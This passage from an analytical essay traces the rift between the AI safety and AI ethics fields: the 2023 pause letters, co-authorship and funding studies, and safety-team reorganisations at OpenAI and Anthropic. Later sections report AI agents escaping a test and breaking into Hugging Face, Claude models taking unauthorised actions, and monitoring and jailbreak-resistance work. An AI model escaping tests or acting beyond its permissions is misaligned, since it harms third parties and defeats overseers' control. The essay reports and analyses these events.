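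People in the community have made little direct reply. When somebody posted the abstract on LessWrong, the community's main forum, the few comments were about how hard it was to read. An article in Transformer defends the field better, although it does not mention the study and also criticises the field's insularity. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropy associated with effective altruism and AI safety. The article points out that for about a decade few other people would do this work. Academics mostly dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, and federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Researchers who know one another can also work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the quickest conferences take about three months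 to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields.

Speed is a good reason to publish before peer review, but not to avoid outside criticism altogether. According to Transformer, specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community keep reinventing existing methods. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. Membership is therefore an informal credential that existing members control. Still, how a community came to hold a belief does not settle whether it is true. Computer science departments that once ignored alignment are also now full of students who want to study it.

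### The letters of 2023

The disagreement became public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the demands reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

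The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. On 31 March its listed authors, Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, published a hostile reply. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

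Their main objection was about who is responsible for harm. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes present harms to "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems. It asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions. The pause letter had warned of "powerful digital minds" that nobody could control. If people come to see AI that way, a company can more easily present the harm its product causes as an accident of technology.

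The reply also attacked the letter's sponsors, calling the institute "a longtermist organization" and associating it with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

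This was effective boundary work, but it did not accurately describe many of the signatories. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, concentrated power and environmental damage, which are also AI ethics concerns. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. The study was a student project with a small group of volunteers, so we cannot infer from it what most signatories thought, but it does show that signing was weak evidence of longtermism.

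A second statement, on 30 May, was a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their support made the warning harder to dismiss as fringe, but it also gave critics a reason to ask why the executives were still building the technology. The following month, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present risks.

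### Which harms should come first

The best argument for giving priority to catastrophic risk is the scale of the possible harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, a 5 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Even if the researchers overestimated the risk a hundredfold, there would be four million expected deaths.

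Safety researchers add that people may be unable to learn from this kind of mistake. Benjamin Rosman, a signatory interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec, said that developers normally revise software after seeing what goes wrong, but that with AI there may be a case where "you only have one shot". In that case, work on prevention would have to start before any documented harm.

The probability is the weak point, because surveys of researchers record opinions about an event that has never happened, and a small change in the estimate can justify almost any budget. The value of a grant also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which is even harder to estimate.

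Ethics researchers start from harms that have already happened to real people, often people with little power to protect themselves. Retesting the system can show whether a remedy worked. Roytburg and Miller use "deferred justice" to describe the fear that victims will have to wait until researchers have dealt with speculative dangers. Fixing present systems also gives companies and regulators practice. Regulators who cannot make a company correct a biased hiring tool will probably struggle to stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

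This argument has its own weakness, because a rule that counts only documented harms would always favour familiar problems. Some ethics researchers have also argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. This objection was much stronger in 2022, when the paper making it appeared, than it is against current AI agents.

Neither argument requires society to ignore the other field's harms, and many experts worry about both kinds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most in the period to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27 per cent), centralised power (24 per cent) and disinformation (22 per cent). These risks do not belong neatly to one field.

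### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide using co-authorship records. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Two human judges checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

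Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. By this measure, 45 per cent of the papers were purely about safety, 46 per cent purely about ethics and the rest mixed. Each author's score was based on their papers. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within one field. If authors in two fields of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about half.

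The divide is real, but the method probably exaggerates it. Co-authors receive the same score for a joint paper, which pushes them towards the same label. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have worked with someone who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have made at least one of their records mixed. The links between the fields must therefore involve people with mixed records, who make up 51 per cent of the authors in the network. The study seems to have assigned these people to one side or the other.

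The word lists also affect how papers are classified. Hate speech and content moderation are on the ethics list, while jailbreaking and safety filters are on the safety list. A paper about a filter for hate speech would therefore count as mixed, even if everyone who worked on it belonged to a trust and safety team.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the fields. The 1 per cent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, and the top 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent. (The abstract attributes the second finding to papers, but the results concern authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the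 general structure of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody else.

Ethics researchers are less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers, which complicates the idea of two separate camps. A chain of at most five links connects 15 per cent of pairs within ethics, compared with 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field and 23.6 per cent of pairs within safety. The cross-field figure is still lower than the 21.5 per cent expected if the field labels were random.

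Co-authorship cannot show whether people read each other's work, use each other's ideas or avoid each other on purpose. The data also don't show which field has more influence over companies. The corpus leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers. They included every FAccT and AIES paper up to July 2025 and a similar number of safety papers, many of them preprints from laboratories. They used a language model to score each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, then sorted the papers into four groups based on the scores.

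| Form of engagement | What it involves | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Not addressing the other field's arguments | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Recognising both agendas but pursuing them separately | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Working on a shared problem while stating the disagreements | 1.2% | 2.1% |

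Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some merit in all four approaches. Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field ignores, and disengagement lets people get on with technical work. Coexistence resembles what Abbott called a division of labour, with one group handling fairness and the other alignment. It can help the fields form a coalition, but problems that involve both fairness and alignment may be overlooked. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging for shared problems, but do not claim that it should replace the other three.

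The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but its test cannot detect intention, so the size of the disengaged group is less damning than it seems. A paper on how a robot handles unfamiliar surroundings counts as disengaged even though it has no reason to discuss discrimination. The scoring is also uncertain. The researchers' judgements initially agreed only modestly with the model's, and they changed some of them after reading the model's reasons, so the better agreement they report is not an independent check.

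Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, though only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers do so. Ethics researchers may have more reason to protest if they think safety research is taking their audience. Safety researchers mention ethics more often than ethics researchers mention safety, but usually in passing.

The two fields engage with each other most directly on values. Among papers that confront the other field or try to bridge the two, about three in ten discuss moral reasoning and a similar share discuss training models on human preferences, compared with about one in ten of the disengaged papers, which do neither. Safety researchers have methods for making a model follow a preference, while ethics researchers ask whose preference it should follow. None of the confronting or bridging papers covers resistance to deliberate attacks,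 which is the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the fields disagree more about evidence than about goals. They surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines. They also saw less advantage in studying people, compared with running automated tests, than social researchers did. Yet the groups largely agreed on how serious four sample risks were, including human extinction and biased decisions, and all wanted more research with people than they were doing.

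Some of their doubts were reasonable, because companies update models faster than researchers can run a careful study. Others were about prestige. One theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss her studies of people as "'woman' research". The survey probably missed the people most hostile to each other, because most participants came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the fields together.

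### Grants and posts

A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at that conference, "the safety groups have money and presence". The available figures support this, but they cover safety much better than ethics.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", Transformer reports. That is roughly $100 million a year. The money goes to universities, nonprofits and individuals, and the category covers more than alignment research. Ahmed also mentioned National Science Foundation grant pools of about $20 million that the community's philanthropies helped set up. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

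There is no comparable total for AI ethics. Its researchers often hold ordinary university posts and receive grants for law, sociology or computer science that aren't labelled as AI ethics, so any comparison based on labelled grants will understate the field's funding. Its methods can also cost more, which means equal grants could produce very different numbers of papers. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees abandoned an experiment with people that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational study at under $1,000.

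Despite the difference in philanthropic funding, the two fields produced almost the same number of papers in Roytburg and Miller's corpus, where 9,634 authors published only safety papers and 7,264 published only ethics papers. These counts don't measure salaries or computing power, but they give no sign that ethics research has disappeared.

Jobs are even harder to count. Applications to MATS, an alignment fellowship, rose about twentyfold in three years, but this measures demand for training, not how many people found work. Google and Microsoft gave only rough totals for their responsible AI staff. The team that Google moved out of DeepMind in 2026 would be hard to assign to either field.

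### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of AI safety often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens in public opinion through three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, or no headlines if they were in the control group. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were or how much they would matter.

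Headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on views of present harms. In the first experiment, participants who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they rated the harms' impact 0.42 points out of ten lower, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. That effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

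This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or misinformation, but it does not show what years of such coverage would do. Ratings also don't make people choose between risks. The same person can give two risks nine out of ten, whereas a funder with one grant has to pick. A ranking would be closer to the funder's decision. The first two experiments included one, but the article focuses on the ratings.

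*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To show that safety had crowded out ethics in these areas, a critic would need to find money or time that would otherwise have gone to ethics. Philanthropy is a poor candidate because effective altruists previously concentrated on causes such as malaria nets. Without AI safety, most of their money would probably have gone to global health or another of their causes, and little to fairness research. The layoffs at Microsoft and Meta are not a clear example either, because product managers and compliance staff took over most of the work.

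Crowding out is more plausible where somebody has a fixed amount of time to divide, such as a legislator drafting a bill or a company team testing a model before launch. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers critics' claims that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and helps companies steer discussion towards the future. The paper asks whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation could draw attention away in this way, but points out that companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. The executives might have been just as prominent if nobody had mentioned extinction, because they run the companies that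 make the technology.

### How "alignment" came to cover moderation

Alignment researchers were also gaining influence over present harms through chatbot training. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text that includes a lot of prejudice and abuse. They then fine-tune it by having people judge its replies and training it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Alignment researchers had worked on this method because many human goals are hard to write down as rules. Once companies were selling chatbots, the judges also had to reward polite refusals and penalise slurs and stereotypes. So "alignment" came to cover text that moderators would call hate speech and ethics researchers would call representational harm.

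Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, analysed developers' documentation of fine-tuning, which they describe as aligning a model's output with "safety". He argues that fine-tuning is a form of social ordering because it reproduces some social hierarchies while changing or flattening others. For example, a chatbot might learn to refuse ethnic jokes but still assume that every nurse is a woman. Zajko concludes that the most important values behind alignment are commercial. However, documents are limited evidence of motive, and a company that removes slurs can be protecting both its customers and its sales. The difference between these motives matters when users like a harmful trait, such as a chatbot's flattery.

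Fine-tuning also changed who did the work. Moderators apply a written policy to each post, while the people who judge chatbot replies produce data that engineers use to change the model. Bo and colleagues complain that researchers treat these people as a source of training data and do not study how AI affects them. This is subordination in Abbott's sense, and it leaves them with little control over the definitions they apply.

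When one field takes over a problem, its researchers can overlook harms that those in the other fields would notice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that counted only toxic replies would record an improvement and miss the bias, which can arise if the training data link a minority's dialect, or even the group's name, to abuse.

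Some philosophers would remove the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety by defining safety broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition that includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their field. Under it, research on biased hiring tools already counts as AI safety. Ethics researchers could then claim a share of safety funding, but they might also have to show results on tests that safety researchers designed.

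## Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

Alignment researchers were gaining work as chatbots spread, but OpenAI still closed three of their groups concerned with the long-term safety of AI between May 2024 and February 2026. In July 2026 it put its remaining safety staff under a research executive. Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, has a large organisation called Safeguards that does trust and safety work, along with some work that responsible AI and alignment could claim.

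### From customer rules to Superalignment

OpenAI's first safety problem with customers was ordinary misuse. In 2020 it began selling access to its language models through an API, which lets other companies build products on a model, and it had to decide what those companies could build. Rosie Campbell joined in mid-2021 to help set up the policies and procedures, and later moved into policy research. Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's early content rules, ran trust and safety from early 2022. After ChatGPT appeared that November, the team's work became more like moderating a social network, although OpenAI's own model wrote one side of every conversation.

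Willner left the post in July 2023, saying he wanted more time with his family. That month OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. They wanted to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The usual fine-tuning relies on human judges, so it stops working once they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, then run it at a very large scale to do the remaining research.

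OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because spread evenly it came to 5 per cent of the 2023 total each year, and the team's share of OpenAI's total computing power would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's capacity tripled, even the full 20 per cent would be less than 7 per cent of the new total.

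In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote that month that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't show how large it was. OpenAI could have argued that it still had more than three of the four years to deliver the compute, but it closed the team that same month, before anyone could hold it to the promise.

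Sutskever and Leike had both just resigned. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*). OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other research teams. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Leike continued his research at Anthropic. Probably few of the designers and philosophers on Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had such good alternatives. Alignment researchers have some individual bargaining power, even when their team has none, because they can take their knowledge to a competitor.

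In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left and that the company was marginalising those who remained. AGI means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

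### Two more closures

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. In October 2024 its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left and the company closed the team. Brundage wrote that he could be "more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Campbell, who had started by setting up rules for API customers and later worked with Brundage, soon left too, citing the closure as one of her reasons. Advising is the weakest kind of settlement in Abbott's list. An adviser who concludes that the company is not ready can do little from inside if executives disagree, and may be more persuasive as an independent critic.

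OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes the company's description of the team's purpose, which was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) gives it the wider aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A brief that wide is not a programme of technical research, although Gizmodo took the team for Superalignment's successor. It would be hard to say what the team had to finish or what decisions it could make. OpenAI gave its members other roles. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

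| Team | Main task | What OpenAI changed | Staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI more intelligent than people | Closed in May 2024 | Moved to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for AGI | Closed in October 2024 | Joined other teams or left |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI in line with the company's mission | Closed in February 2026 | Given other roles |
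| Safety Systems | Safety training and testing of models | Placed under research in July 2026 | New interim head |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks | Lost its own head by August 2026; closure disputed | Separate leads for each risk |

These changes did not give the work to trust and safety or responsible AI staff. Only Superalignment was strictly an alignment research team, and its members moved under managers with other priorities. The closures therefore resemble the break-up of Meta's Responsible AI team, whose specialists kept their jobs but could no longer decide as a group what to work on.

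### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues that week that he was leaving, according to WIRED, which had seen the memo. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

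Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work covered alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards. With rule-based rewards, developers write rules for what a good answer or refusal should contain, and software uses them to score the model's replies during training. A policy on what users may ask for becomes part of how the model behaves, so the department was already applying alignment's methods to trust and safety's questions.

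Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. This is a sensible reason for integration, since a separate department is of little use if its review of one model takes longer than the wait for the next. According to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, OpenAI also argued that people need to understand what a model can do to make good decisions about safety, and its safety implications to make good decisions about research.

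A newsletter essay, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, instead criticises the reporting line. Glaese reports to Chen, so when safety staff want to delay a model and researchers do not, the dispute goes to an executive whose main job is research. Glaese also has to weigh both sides herself first. The criticism is fair, but the change may have been smaller than it looked. Stan notes that OpenAI had already placed its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years.

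The reorganisation benefited alignment as an occupation. Its most senior manager now had authority over research as well as over the people who test models for dangerous abilities and set the rules for refusals. But safety was no longer a separate department with a head who could disagree with research from the outside.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team in July 2024 and had stepped down by the following spring, when he announced that he was an intern at the company and building things again.

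In mid-August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate risks, such as biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and concluded that no single team still had an overview of all the risks.

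OpenAI denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI), all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its first version and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin added the denial to her article but did not change the original text. She noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story, and that OpenAI had not previously said who was in charge of this work.

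The accounts agree that different people now lead on different risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which depends partly on what "team" means. The *Financial Times* reported that they work in existing teams, while OpenAI said they work under Jain. Both could be true if the existing teams are part of Jain's department. Engadget issued its correction after a statement from OpenAI, so the correction is not independent confirmation.

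It matters more whether anyone has the time and authority to combine the results. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved both hacking skill and a willingness to do something nobody had asked for, so a cybersecurity lead might treat it as evidence of a dangerous ability and an alignment researcher as a failure of training. None of the three areas in OpenAI's statement obviously covers a model that acts on goals of its own. Jain can combine the findings but also has to run the rest of safety, whereas a head of preparedness could do it full-time. OpenAI is probably right that the specialists still work on the same risks and answer to the same person, but they have lost a leader whose only job was to argue about catastrophic risk.

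OpenAI's stated reasons leave it unclear whether it disbanded the team to integrate safety work with model development or to save money. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Engadget also links the change to "streamlining" before a public share sale, while chief executive Sam Altman was telling employees to drop "side quests". Engadget's original text mentions staff cuts, but Constantin says nobody appears to have lost a job. If so, OpenAI can't have saved much beyond the cost of a layer of management.

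### The head of ethics

In the same month, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported another departure, that of Chloé Bakalar. CTech dates Bakalar's appointment to August 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) says Bakalar left after less than a year. Neither account gives a reason, names a successor or describes the job. Engadget calls Bakalar "ethics lead" and CTech "ethics chief", so it is hard to tell how much authority the role carried.

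This makes the episode weak evidence that OpenAI was pushing ethics out. Bakalar left during a general change of management in which the company also lost its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. One of Axios' sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, but was speaking about the leadership as a whole. The episode does show how little time Bakalar had to build the personal contacts that ethics staff depend on at a company that keeps reorganising.

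The turnover went well beyond ethics. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams at OpenAI, left in July, as did Achiam. Axios also cites a WIRED report of a messy reorganisation of the teams that align the company's most powerful models. An alignment team needs people who remember which training methods failed and why, so such a reorganisation can do harm even if it gives the team more formal authority.

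### Anthropic's Safeguards organisation

Much of the work of Anthropic's Safeguards organisation would be familiar to a Facebook moderator. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the staff write the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude models, and enforce it by warning users or closing accounts. They also compare uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material and investigate organised abuse. The staff include engineers and specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence.

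These teams differ from those at social media companies mainly in that they can intervene before the harm is done. Anthropic's Safeguards team runs classifiers, versions of Claude that each look for one kind of violation during a conversation. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that change how Claude replies, or occasionally stop the reply. People review some cases, but software does much of the routine work, as it increasingly does at Meta and TikTok.

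Neither Anthropic's 2025 description of Safeguards nor the company's Transparency Hub, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, mentions an earlier team called trust and safety. They therefore don't establish that Safeguards is a renamed trust and safety team. Comparing tasks is more informative, because Safeguards does several things that trust and safety departments seldom did.

One of them is testing for bias, a standard responsible AI method. Before a release, staff ask the model about subjects such as jobs and healthcare, and check whether mentioning a person's sex, race or religion changes the answers unfairly. Safeguards also works with the teams that fine-tune Claude. When Safeguards finds harmful replies in testing, it can ask those teams to update the reward models, which score replies during training. In the case of the chatbot that abuses an ethnic group, one organisation could write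 the rule, compare the replies about different groups, install a filter and ask for the model to be retrained.

Anthropic gives an example of safety work changing a product. Before it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, tests showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Its Safeguards team developed new ways to detect this and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. The example comes from the company itself and involves a harm that managers generally want to prevent. It doesn't show what would happen if the remedy were expensive.

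The company's wording also suggests limits to Safeguards' authority. Safeguards designs and enforces the Usage Policy, but it only "influences" training and works "with" the fine-tuning teams, who presumably have the final say over the model. In Abbott's terms, Safeguards has full jurisdiction over users' conduct and shared jurisdiction over the model's conduct.

### Misuse and misalignment in one team

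In 2025 Anthropic set up a ten-person Safeguards Research Team to work on resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), automated red teaming and monitoring. The team covers both misuse by people and misalignment of the model itself. Specialists usually treat these as separate problems, but some of the methods are the same. Software that scans a long series of actions for signs that a user is planning a cyberattack can also check for signs that an AI agent is planning one without being asked.

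The researchers work closely with the staff who run the filters and write the policies. They expected this to give them early signs of misalignment and quick feedback on whether their methods worked. These colleagues see real attacks every day, while alignment researchers outside a company usually have to invent attacks for their experiments. The researchers can also help the policy staff by building tools for problems too big for human reviewers.

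Safeguards shares Anthropic's safety work with other teams. The Transparency Hub also mentions an Alignment Science team and a Frontier Red Team, which studies emerging dangers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk, requires stronger protections for models that reach certain thresholds. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic says it also assesses discrimination and child safety, but the policy sets no such thresholds for them. A specialist who finds that Claude gives worse medical answers to one group can report it, but no threshold obliges the company to act. So although Anthropic has brought together much of the work of all three occupations, its strictest rules protect against the harms that AI safety researchers name first.

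### Influence and independence

OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed safety staff close to the people who build models, and both say this makes the staff more effective. OpenAI's arrangement had its first public test a month after the July reorganisation, when the company slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. At the start of September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Only trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber capabilities at first.

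The specialists' findings clearly mattered, since they delayed a major product and restricted part of it. It is much less clear that they mattered because of integration. OpenAI had just had to explain the attack on Hugging Face, and it might have launched cautiously that month however its safety teams were arranged.

The independence of safety teams became the issue in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. The company said an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. Korbak said that talking to METR, a nonprofit OpenAI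 had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack, was his job, and that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with it.

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the dismissals were fair. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to enforce rules about them. But the researchers' letter also says that the dismissals and the company's statements about them have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who deal with outside evaluators now know that they may lose their jobs over a misjudgement. Alignment researchers seem to need outside evaluators for the same reason Gebru's team at Google needed to publish.

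Safety staff can work alongside the model builders and remain independent as long as they have another route for reporting bad news. According to the Transparency Hub, Anthropic's employees can report concerns through an emergency system, a general forum or an anonymous channel for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also publishes risk reports every three to six months and shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members. Outside parties can review the reports. These procedures are good on paper, but the hub describes no case in which they changed a decision. OpenAI's researchers had already been fired when they addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

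### Who can stop a model

Safety specialists at OpenAI formally have an advisory role. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The board once had more power than any safety team. Lawfare describes the original structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the company and most of its directors had no financial stake in the business. In November 2023 the directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days, so the board's power to remove him had little effect without the support of employees and investors.

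Company leaders ordered the pauses of 2026. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some of OpenAI's researchers, who couldn't order a pause themselves, had signed a public petition, "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

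Anthropic's decisions that summer show that a pause can be only loosely tied to formal risk assessment. In mid-August, the company said in a 186-page report that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that less than three weeks later, the company revealed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions. The two statements are consistent, because a company can do more than its rules require. But a company can more easily shorten or refuse a discretionary pause than one triggered by a test result.

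In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

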